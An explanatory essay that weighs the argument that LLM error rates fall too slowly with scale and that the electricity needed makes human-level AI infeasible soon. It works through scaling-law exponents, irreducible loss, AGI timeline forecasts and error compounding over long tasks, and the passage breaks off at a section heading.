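# Error-rate and energy objections to human-level AI from large language models

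## What the objection says and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and underlie systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2020 developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Several companies expect this approach to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some scientists argue that it cannot do so soon. In its simplest form, their objection is that the models make too many mistakes, that bigger models make only slightly fewer, and that a model big enough to be as reliable as a person would need more electricity than anyone can supply.

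A looser version of the objection is common in conversation. Mounk, in *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, describes people who dismiss forecasts of mass job loss or dangerous AI because they think the technology will run out of water or other resources first. Andy Masley, the writer he interviews, replies that AI's footprint looks ordinary compared with that of other industries, given its hundreds of millions to billions of users. That is a fair answer about present use, but it doesn't rebut the scientists' argument, which is about how much more computing each successive improvement takes.

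### Five premises

The most explicit version comes from Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, and Sauro Succi, a physicist at the Italian Institute of Technology. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, conclude that raising LLMs to the reliability that science demands is "intractable by any reasonable measure". As an argument about AGI, the reasoning has five premises:

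1. Progress in LLMs comes from scaling, that is, from more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more data and more computing.
2. Scaling cuts errors very slowly.
3. Human-level work needs far fewer errors than the models now make.
4. The computing required takes more electricity than the world can supply.
5. Gains in efficiency, from better chips and better methods, will not close the gap in time.

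Coveney and Succi provide material for the first four. The fifth is often left unstated, but the argument fails without it, because a computation that needs a hundred times too much electricity today may be affordable after a decade of hardware improvements.

Each premise can be tested separately, against different evidence. Whether progress comes from scaling depends on how developers made their recent models. The claim that errors fall slowly depends on fitted curves, and on whether the quantity in those curves is an error rate. The electricity premise is a multiplication that anyone can redo with other inputs. Someone might accept that scaling cuts errors slowly and still expect AGI by 2030, because they think the gains now come from something other than scaling.

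The premise about human-level work depends on which standard of accuracy is used. Coveney and Succi write that LLMs make far too many mistakes for most of science and for professions such as law and teaching. But they take their standard from computer simulation, where physicists expect the error to shrink towards zero as the grid gets finer. Lawyers and biologists also make mistakes, and catch many of them by checking, so an LLM could match them while falling well short of numerical convergence.

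### How the models work and what they consume

An LLM reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* says that "just predicting the next token" is mechanically accurate, but that models have had to build complex representations of language to predict so well.

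The network acquires this skill in pre-training, the first stage of training and for years the one that took nearly all the computing. Developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They then usually train the model further to follow instructions. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples, also go through a stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. The trained model writes out long working before it answers. Running a finished model is called inference. Longer working means more tokens, so reasoning models shift part of the computing from training, which happens once, to inference, which happens with every question.

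The measure of success in pre-training is the loss, the model's average surprise at the true next token. If the model gave that token a probability p, its surprise is −ln p, in units called nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a surprise of 0.11 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Loss is therefore not the share of wrong answers. After the words "for lunch I had a", many continuations are acceptable, and even a perfect predictor will often give a low probability to the one the writer chose, so some of the loss is irreducible. Coveney and Succi call the loss a "pseudo-metric", accept that a slightly wrong next word often does no harm, and note that in rare cases a model has improved while its loss rose. They expect the difference between loss and performance to "melt away" once LLMs have to do quantitative science. The objection depends heavily on that expectation, because its evidence for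 slow progress is about loss.

That evidence takes the form of power laws. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, write the law as L = A/N^α, where L is the loss, N is the amount of some resource (parameters, data or computing), A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Halving L takes 2^(1/α) times the resource. A typical grid method in physics has an exponent of 2, so it needs 1.4 times as much. Random-sampling methods have an exponent of ½ and need four times as much, which physicists already regard as poor. Succi and colleagues put the exponents for LLMs between 0.05 and 0.10, which means halving the loss takes roughly a thousand to a million times the resource.

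The word "wall" can mislead in this debate. Succi and colleagues use it only for a negative exponent, where more data would make the model worse, and they agree that nobody has found one over many orders of magnitude. They object to the resources that further scaling would require.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training or running a model takes. It turns into energy by a simple division:

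energy = compute ÷ operations per unit of energy

Suppose, in round numbers, that a training run takes 10^26 operations on hardware that performs 10^12 operations per joule. The run uses 10^14 joules, or about 28 gigawatt-hours. Hardware ten times as efficient would cut that to 2.8 gigawatt-hours, and so would a training method that reached the same result with a tenth of the operations. Researchers call the saving from better methods algorithmic efficiency. The premise about efficiency gains is a claim about how fast hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency can improve.

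Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Energy, measured in watt-hours, is power multiplied by time. A one-gigawatt data centre that runs all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours. Coveney and Highfield (2026) say in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* that incremental improvements to LLMs use tens of gigawatt-hours of electricity now and will soon use hundreds. The same data centre would use 50 gigawatt-hours in about two days and 300 in under two weeks. Such a run may therefore be limited less by the yearly energy total than by whether anyone can assemble a gigawatt of chips and grid connection in one place.

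Coveney and Succi compare the gigawatts used by AI with the brain's 20 watts and get a ratio of about a hundred million. This ratio compares the power used by an installation that may serve millions of people with the power used by one person's brain. Comparing the energy used per finished task would be fairer. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day.

### Three conclusions that critics draw

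Sceptics of LLMs often sound as if they agree with one another, but they defend at least three different conclusions:

- Scaling up pre-training alone will not produce AGI.
- No system built on an LLM will produce it, however its developers train or equip it.
- No such system will produce it soon.

The claim that pre-training alone will not produce AGI is compatible with AGI arriving in 2028, if reinforcement learning, tools or some new idea provides what pre-training lacks. The claim that no LLM-based system will ever reach AGI requires an argument about what these networks can learn. A shortage of electricity doesn't establish that claim, because shortages are temporary. The error-and-energy objection bears most directly on when AGI might arrive.

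Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, defends the narrowest of the three claims. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field has gone back to research, "just with big computers", according to Transformer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". Taken literally, this is the same narrow claim, but his research commits him to a broader one. He is building systems that predict an abstract summary of a scene instead of its words or pixels, and that learn from the results of their own actions, because he thinks they could learn more effectively than any LLM. His argument is about how machines learn and doesn't depend on the price of electricity.

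Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, comes closest to holding all three. In an essay for Fortune (2025), he recalls writing in March 2022 that there were "serious holes in the scaling argument". He has since said in a lecture, reported by R&D World, that scaling laws are mere empirical observations like Moore's law, which "ran out". His main complaint is that LLMs fail on cases unlike their training data. But he wants hybrid systems with specialised parts, and one of those parts could be an LLM, so he may not rule out every system built on one.

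Coveney and Succi write that their article "only considers LLMs", which they distinguish from reasoning models and agents, and the goal they call intractable is scientific reliability. Coveney and Highfield go further, arguing that reasoning models and agents share the limits of the underlying architecture, and that AGI will require closer attention to how the brain works, including its analogue nature. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a weaker claim. He argues that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models needs much more compute than pre-training did to achieve a given improvement. This is a reason to expect slower or more expensive progress, but it doesn't prove that progress will stop.

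People usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for researchers, for the opinion of the wider field. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that 76 percent of 475 researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question covers all current approaches, not only LLMs, and doesn't set a date or mention errors or electricity. A researcher who expects AGI in five years from scaling plus one new idea could still answer "unlikely". Francesca Rossi, who led the study, has a roughly similar view about method. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* reports that she thinks AGI, if it comes, will combine neural networks with structured reasoning.

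Two thirds of the survey's participants worked in academia and just over half in North America, according to The Decoder. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Respondents chose which themes to answer, and the response rate was 31 percent for embodied AI (AAAI, 2025) and 36 percent for AI perception versus reality (AAAI, *AI Perception vs. Reality*). The 76 percent may therefore describe only those who chose the questions on AGI. If a third of the 475 respondents did, the 76 percent represents about 120 people.

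The more recent *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026), a November essay by six philosophers and computer scientists, gives energy a different role. It calls the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". The essay responds to a paper by Alan Chan and co-authors, who predict that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that superhuman AI will quickly follow. It argues that nobody can give a roadmap. Progress depends on architecture, hardware, data and training environments, any of which may hold it up, and may also require discoveries in cognitive science that no one has made. The essay also questions why, if people do not know how to build a machine more intelligent than themselves, the machines they build would know.

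Without a roadmap, nobody can be sure whether AGI is near or far off. This is a good reason to call the companies' claim "highly uncertain", as Hattiangadi and colleagues first do, but a weaker reason to call it pure speculation, as they do later. Engineers have also built machines that can do things they cannot do themselves, such as the strongest chess programs, which would beat the people who wrote them.

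The essay predicts that AI's energy demand will reach 3 percent of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the increase. (The figure is probably a share of electricity, since 3 percent of all energy would be several times as much.) Hattiangadi and colleagues worry that the industry will get this power and heat the planet with it, whereas the error-and-energy objection assumes that the industry cannot get enough. Both worries could come true at different scales of demand, but evidence that AI will do a lot of harm by burning gas doesn't show that the industry will run short of power.

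### What "soon" means

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters have different milestones in mind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, uses the loosest one. He has said that AGI is already here, but his example was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. R&D World also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who uses the term in a sense closer to the ordinary one, expects AGI within a couple of years.

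The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey answers from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction.

| Who | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though unevenly | Within a couple of years | R&D World |
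| Superforecasters | 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert 8 hours or more | 2028 (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts | The same software tasks | 2030 (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| US public | The same software tasks | 2037 (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median, if it comes this century) | Forecasting Research Institute |
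| AI experts | The same professional standard | 2050 (median, if it comes this century) | Forecasting Research Institute |

The superforecasters expect AI to complete day-long software tasks in 2028 and to reach the professional milestone nineteen years later, so the word "every" makes a large difference to the forecast date. The professional milestone is also harder to reach than AGI as most people define it, because it requires beating nine out of ten professionals rather than matching a typical one. The software milestone allows one failure in five, a much lower standard than the critics mean by reliability.

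According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who work on the AI Futures group's forecasts, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a further small shift towards earlier dates. The update tracks a narrower milestone, which is when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

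The objection is strongest against the early dates. New power stations and grid connections take years to build, so an electricity shortage could push a milestone from 2028 into the 2030s. A critic who wanted to rule out 2047 on the same grounds would have to show that two decades of new chips, methods and power stations will not be enough.

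## Working out what scaling laws imply about error

Critics who claim that errors fall too slowly still take their exponents from measurements in two papers, one published by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and the other by DeepMind researchers in 2022. The models measured are small and old by the standards of 2026, and did not have the later training that produces a reasoning model.

### The fitted laws

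Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and recorded the loss on text the models had not seen. On logarithmic axes the loss fell along a straight line as they increased any one resource, provided the others were plentiful. A straight line on such axes is a power law. For parameters it reads

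L = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c, about 8.8 × 10^13, is the size at which the formula gives a loss of 1 nat. The laws for data and compute have the same form with other constants. The last column of this table extends each law to a tenth of the loss, which takes 10^(1/exponent) times the resource.

| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss when the resource doubles | Multiple for a tenth of the loss |
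|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 10^13 |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | 10^10.5 |
| Compute, spent on the best model size | 0.050 | 3% | 10^20 |

Kaplan and colleagues did not expect the lines to continue that far. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has to level off at some floor. They guessed that it would do so at or before about 1.7 nats, but called their numbers highly uncertain. They added that the distance from this floor would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and that a small decrease in that distance might mean a significant gain in quality.

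Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, most of them larger than the earlier ones, and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^a is the loss that comes from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the loss that comes from too little training. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more resources can remove. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

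These exponents are several times larger than those of 2020, but they describe how fast the reducible loss shrinks, not the total loss. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the floor out of a fit to data from six models of one family changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the fit almost ten times worse. The paper concludes that omitting the floor leads to "dramatic underestimation" of the exponents.

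The 2022 values were also flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and repeated the fit, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula gives a recommended ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 from the original. Hoffmann's team had used the ratio of 20 for its own large model, Chinchilla.

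### From a tenth of the error to 10^20 times the compute

Coveney and Succi start from the 2020 scaling laws and treat the loss as the error of a computer simulation. Their benchmark is random sampling, or the Monte Carlo method, which is often the best method scientists have for problems with thousands of dimensions. Its exponent of 1/2 means that cutting the error to a tenth takes 10^(1/0.5) = 100 times the compute.

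For LLMs, the two physicists use an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous. Reducing the error to a tenth then takes 10^(1/0.1) = 10^10 times the resources. For power consumption, they use the compute exponent, 0.05, and get a factor of 10^(1/0.05) = 10^20, which no improvement in chips or power stations could supply.

The arithmetic is correct, but the factors of 10^10 and 10^20 measure different resources. Coveney and Succi describe 10^10 as compute, although it comes from exponents near 0.1, which apply to data and parameters. Only 10^20 follows from the compute law, so it is the factor relevant to electricity use.

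They also plot an LLM's error against its number of parameters, from an error of 1 at 10^14 parameters to 0.1 at 10^24. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the starting point corresponds to a loss of about 1 nat. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to level off by the time the loss fell to 1.7 nats, so the whole plotted line lies where they thought the formula would fail.

The comparison with Monte Carlo is also weak because Monte Carlo simulations usually estimate an average, such as the pressure of a gas, while an LLM has to learn a complicated function of its input. Coveney and Succi partly acknowledge this. A fairer comparison would be with a method that reproduces a whole function on a grid, and the LLM does well against that. A text of 100 ten-letter words is a point in a space of about 1,000 dimensions. A grid method's exponent is its order of accuracy, typically 2, divided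 by the number of dimensions, so here it would be 0.002. To reach an exponent of 0.1, the method would need an order of 100, which Coveney and Succi call "completely unimaginable".

### Why the exponents are small

Coveney and Succi offer two causes for the small exponents. If either were right, it might show that the problem is built into LLMs.

Their main explanation concerns the shape of probability distributions. They argue that a network that turned Gaussian (bell-shaped) inputs into Gaussian outputs could learn very little, so learning depends on nonlinear steps that distort the bell. In complex systems, such distortions often produce fat tails, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than in a bell curve. Estimates from fat-tailed data need many more samples, so uncertainty persists as the data grow.

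However, their worked case doesn't produce a small exponent. They take a strongly fat-tailed distribution, cut it off at 100 times its typical width, and find that a measure of spread that emphasises extreme values is about 100 times the ordinary one. Reaching the accuracy of a Gaussian process would then take 100², or 10,000, times as many samples. They get this figure from the usual square-root rule, so the exponent is still 1/2. The fat tail multiplies the number of samples needed by a constant, which cannot turn an exponent of 1/2 into 0.1. A distribution with infinite variance could lower the exponent, but they set that case aside because real data are finite. They also concede that a non-Gaussian output need not have a fat tail.

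The other proposed cause is spurious correlations, meaning patterns that a random process could have produced. The argument relies on a theorem by the mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo. Among all binary strings of n digits, the share that can be compressed by a fraction κ is about 2^(−κn). With κ = 0.13 and n = 1,024, genuine regularities are outnumbered by about 10^39 to one. But this counts all possible strings, nearly all of which are noise, whereas developers train models on human writing, which is not a random sample of those strings. If spurious patterns overwhelmed the real ones as data grew, models would get worse at predicting unseen text, but in the scaling experiments they got better.

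Several groups have other explanations. In 2026, Succi and colleagues themselves turned to a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. They put d at around 100 for LLMs, which gives 0.04. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* casts doubt on whether such a theory applies to text, because tokens are discrete and have no obvious smooth surface to lie on. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead predict the data exponent from two measurable properties of language: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and matched the exponents of models they trained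 on two text datasets.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) attributes the scaling law for model size to networks packing many features into few dimensions. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that the data exponent predicted from language statistics, 0.14 to 0.19, fits early training, but that later training follows a steeper law with an exponent of about 1/3. On that evidence, the exponent changes during training.

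This means nobody has shown that the measured exponents are an unavoidable consequence of how LLMs learn, although it doesn't make them any larger. The calculation of 10^20 therefore depends on the measurements alone.

### Taking the floor into account

Coveney and Succi concede that equating loss with error is "not entirely correct". Their reason is that pushing the loss too low can make a model worse, through overtraining. The irreducible loss is a more serious difficulty for the calculation. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the total loss cannot fall below 1.69 nats however much compute a developer spends, so a tenfold cut in total loss is impossible, and it was never the goal. A model at the floor would assign every possible next word exactly the right probability. (Whether LLMs must always make some factual mistakes is a separate question, with its own proofs.)

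Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, makes a convenient example:

- Too few parameters: 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 0.083 nats
- Too little training: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.163 nats
- Reducible loss: about 0.25 nats
- Total loss: 1.69 + 0.25 = 1.94 nats

Only 13 percent of the loss is avoidable. To cut the avoidable part to a tenth, a developer can shrink both terms tenfold. That takes 10^(1/0.34), or about 870, times as many parameters and 10^(1/0.28), or about 3,700, times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so it grows by the product of the two:

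870 × 3,700 ≈ 3.2 million ≈ 10^6.5

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that when a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent ab/(a + b). Here the exponent is 0.154, and 1/0.154 is again 6.5. The corrected fit is somewhat more favourable.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
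|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 nats | 1.82 nats |
| Reducible loss of Chinchilla | 0.25 nats | 0.16 nats |
| Total loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 nats | 1.97 nats |
| Compute exponent of the reducible loss | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Compute for a tenth of the reducible loss | 10^6.5 times | 10^5.6 times |

Coveney and Succi write that the 2022 work "conveys essentially the same message" as that of 2020. The 2022 work does show diminishing returns, but the increase in compute needed for a tenfold improvement falls from a factor of 10^20 to 10^6.5, because the improvement is now one a model can actually achieve.

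A factor of 10^6.5 is still enormous. The model would have about 60 trillion parameters and train on about 5,000 trillion tokens, using around 2 × 10^30 operations, some 20,000 times as many as a run of 10^26 operations. If human-level work required a tenth of Chinchilla's reducible loss, and pre-training were the only way to get it, the objection would be strong even with the floor included.

Succi and colleagues have responded to the point about the floor, which they call a pedestal. They accept that it exists and show that it lowers the effective exponent of the total loss, because the curve flattens as it nears the floor. They conclude that the effective exponent in large models is the small one, and that the "lenient" reading does not remove the problem for LLMs. They are right about the curve. With the Hoffmann values, the effective compute exponent of Chinchilla's total loss is 0.154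 × 0.25 / 1.94, or about 0.02, which is even lower than the 0.05 reported in 2020.

A low effective exponent may mean only that little avoidable loss remains, so it cannot show that the remaining errors are impractical to remove. A model that had reached the loss floor would predict text as well as possible, yet its effective exponent would be zero, the worst value on this measure.

### From loss to correct answers

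Whether 0.25 nats is a lot depends on which mistakes it reflects. Loss is an average over every token, including many that hardly matter and many that nobody could predict. Suppose that one token in a hundred decides whether a solution is right, and that the model's chance of producing the correct token there rises from 10 to 90 percent. The average loss falls by only ln(9)/100, or 0.022 nats, about 1 percent of Chinchilla's total.

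Hoffmann and colleagues provide a real example by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters, much less training text and about the same training compute. Their formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 nats and Chinchilla 1.94, a difference of 3 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the score rose from 60.0 to 67.6 percent, so the share of wrong answers fell by 19 percent. The reducible loss, which is the part above the formula's floor, also falls by 19 percent. The exact match is a coincidence, but it illustrates why reducible loss is more informative than total loss.

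Researchers usually predict benchmark scores from compute in two steps, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. They first fit the loss as a function of compute, then fit the benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the loss. For the second step, they may use the loss on the benchmark's own questions instead of the loss on general text. Weak models score near chance and strong models near the maximum, while in between a small fall in loss raises the score a lot.

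The amount of scaling needed for reliability depends heavily on the steepness of the S-curve. Near the top of a curve that ends at 100 percent, the share of wrong answers shrinks exponentially as the loss falls, so cutting errors to a tenth requires reducing the loss by ln(10) divided by the slope. The table combines this with the Hoffmann values, starting from Chinchilla's 0.25 nats and using illustrative slopes.

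| Slope of the S-curve, per nat | Fall in loss for a tenth of the errors | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.06 nats | about 6 times |
| 20 | 0.12 nats | about 60 times |
| 10 | 0.23 nats | about 50 million times |
| 7 | 0.33 nats | impossible, since only 0.25 nats remain |

The same scaling law for loss is therefore compatible with errors that take little compute to remove and with errors that no amount of pre-training will remove. An S-curve from chance (25 percent) to 100 percent, fitted through the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla, has a slope of about 7. That favours the critics, at least on whether bigger pre-training alone would make a model of this kind highly reliable. But this is weak evidence, because the curve is fitted to only two points, from models that differ in their ratio of size to data.

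Better but mixed evidence on the relation has appeared in 2026. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of 14 million to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve for each task regardless of training strategy, with better results at lower loss. Lourie and colleagues draw on an earlier finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if their training data are the same. But they also cite a study of their own in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved predictably with scale.

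Averaging seems to be part of the trouble. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the usual S-curve for assuming that one average is enough to predict performance on every task, and instead trains a network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also looks for measures specific to each task, because the general loss can stop being informative about a task while the model is still changing.

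*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a method for forecasting a larger model's unaided score from the pattern of small models' scores when they are given hints. The hints let the small models score above zero on problems they could not otherwise solve. The method's median error was 4.3 percentage points, while a standard law that predicts accuracy from scale alone missed by 21 points. If ordinary forecasts are this inaccurate for the next model in a series, a forecast over 20 orders of magnitude of compute has little value, whether it comes from a critic or an enthusiast.

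Coveney and Succi leave reasoning models out of their argument, and say that such models make the loss an even weaker guide to performance. They discuss GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI relied on larger-scale pre-training, and which cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as its predecessor, GPT-4o. They report that it wrote better but did not improve substantially in mathematics or science, and they contrast it with o3, which OpenAI trained to reason. The exclusion matters because this example is evidence against relying on pre-training alone, but does not show how far reinforcement learning can raise mathematical ability. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 do not describe reinforcement learning. Coveney and Succi also think it "highly unlikely" that agents built from LLMs will scale sustainably, but they give no calculation for these agents.

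### Extrapolating an exam score

Another version of the argument plots a benchmark score directly, which avoids converting loss into errors. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) draws an S-curve of scores on MMLU-Pro, a newer variant of MMLU, against training compute. The curve reaches 90 percent, which the essay treats as a stand-in for AGI, at about 10^25 operations. It reaches 95 percent at 5.6 times that compute and flattens there. Shukla concludes that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI".

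The curve passes through two anchor points, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 operations and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25. An S-curve has at least three unknowns (midpoint, steepness and ceiling), and two points cannot determine them all. The ceiling near 95 percent is therefore largely an assumption. Shukla tried other families of curves and took their agreement at high compute as evidence that the result is robust, but the families named in the essay all level off by design.

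The essay also appears to use the wrong exponent. It calls 0.34 a compute exponent and credits it to Hoffmann and colleagues, but in their formula it is the exponent for parameters. Their formula implies a compute exponent of about 0.15, outside the essay's uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. The mistake doesn't help Shukla's case, since a smaller exponent would mean slower progress, but it means the essay's curve isn't the Hoffmann law in another form.

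Even if one accepts the curve, it is odd evidence for a barrier to AGI. The curve reaches 90 percent at about 10^25 operations, the compute the essay assigns to Claude 4.1, so by this definition a model that already existed had enough training compute for AGI. Few people would accept that. More likely, 90 percent on a multiple-choice exam is a poor definition of AGI. Shukla calls the benchmark a "practical, if imperfect, proxy". It does not test whether a model can carry out a project over several days or notice that a plan has gone wrong.

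Progress near the top of a scale also looks smaller when measured in percentage points. The essay presents going from 90 to 95 percent as a small gain, but it halves the number of wrong answers. If 5.6 times the compute halves the errors, the exponent is ln(2)/ln(5.6), or 0.40, not far below that of Monte Carlo. At that rate, cutting errors to a tenth would take about 300 times the compute. The curve cannot continue at that rate because its ceiling keeps at least 5 percent of answers wrong. The wall in the chart comes from that ceiling, and the two data points are not independent evidence for it.

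### How steeply the returns diminish

The critics are right that each further improvement from pre-training takes much more compute than the last, and researchers who work on scaling laws accept this. Kaplan and colleagues described diminishing returns in 2020, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, notes that when the scaling exponent is small, multiplying the compute many times over may reduce the loss only modestly.

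The Hoffmann values show how modestly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the reducible loss that is left, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla:

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 nats | |
| 10 | 0.173 nats | 0.074 nats |
| 100 | 0.122 nats | 0.052 nats |
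| 1,000 | 0.085 nats | 0.036 nats |

These figures assume that the law holds well beyond the training runs used to fit it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) stresses that an exponent describes one family of models over the interval in which researchers measured it. The law is also hard to measure. Lourie and colleagues found that in small models no law was visible when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and that they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Better data or training methods can also shift the curve, so a developer reaches the same loss with less compute.

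With data and methods held fixed, though, a developer who can only enlarge pre-training pays ten times as much for each step as for the one before and gets about 30 percent less improvement from it.

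## Working out how errors add up over long tasks

An error rate that hardly matters in a short answer can ruin a long piece of work. Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that LLMs are "doomed" for this reason, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the argument in September 2025. His argument, which doesn't mention electricity, supports the premise that human-level work needs far fewer errors than models now make, because a model that works for hours has many more chances to make a mistake than one answering an exam question.

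### The compounding argument

LLMs are autoregressive, meaning that each new token depends on the earlier ones, mistakes included. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of texts that can still turn out correct. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

The same formula applies to larger steps, such as the lines of a calculation or the actions of an agent (an LLM that uses tools repeatedly to reach a goal).

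| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on Stanford's computer science website, accepts the mathematics and lists three assumptions behind it: errors are equally likely at every step, they are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from one. The post says that dropping any of these makes success fall more slowly. That is true if the model can recover from errors, but if errors become more likely as the work goes on, success falls faster than the formula predicts. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether training might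 pull a model back towards the truth.

The assumption that errors are never repaired is hard to believe for single tokens. Suppose a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens of working and reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time. To do that without repairing errors, it could make a fatal error in only about one token in 95,000. The model probably makes more mistakes than that and corrects some of them a few lines later.

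### The same formula in terms of length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions and solve for the length of task that a model completes with a given chance of success. For a 50 percent chance it is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e)

This gives 69 steps at 99 percent per step, 693 at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. Improving from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the feasible task ten times as long, but on a test of single steps it would look as if progress had stopped. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can create the illusion that progress is slowing.

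A critic can fairly reply that raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent means removing nine errors in ten, which takes far more compute under the scaling laws. For a small per-step error rate e, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 0.69/e steps, so a task ten times as long requires an error rate one-tenth as high. The disagreement is about how much compute that reduction takes.

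Past progress gives a rough answer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates of the length of software task that models can complete, measured by how long a human programmer takes. The estimates come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, so by the compounding formula the error rate fell about 180-fold in three years. With the compute exponent of 0.05 that Coveney and Succi use, this would have taken 180^20, or about 10^45, times as much compute. Nobody had nearly that much, so the improvement can't have come from moving along the 2020 curve.

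In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus thinks much of the recent gain comes from code interpreters, checking programs and other tools around the model. If so, this is a good argument against pure scaling, but it also weakens the energy argument, which assumes that only scaling can remove errors.

### Experiments on long runs of simple steps

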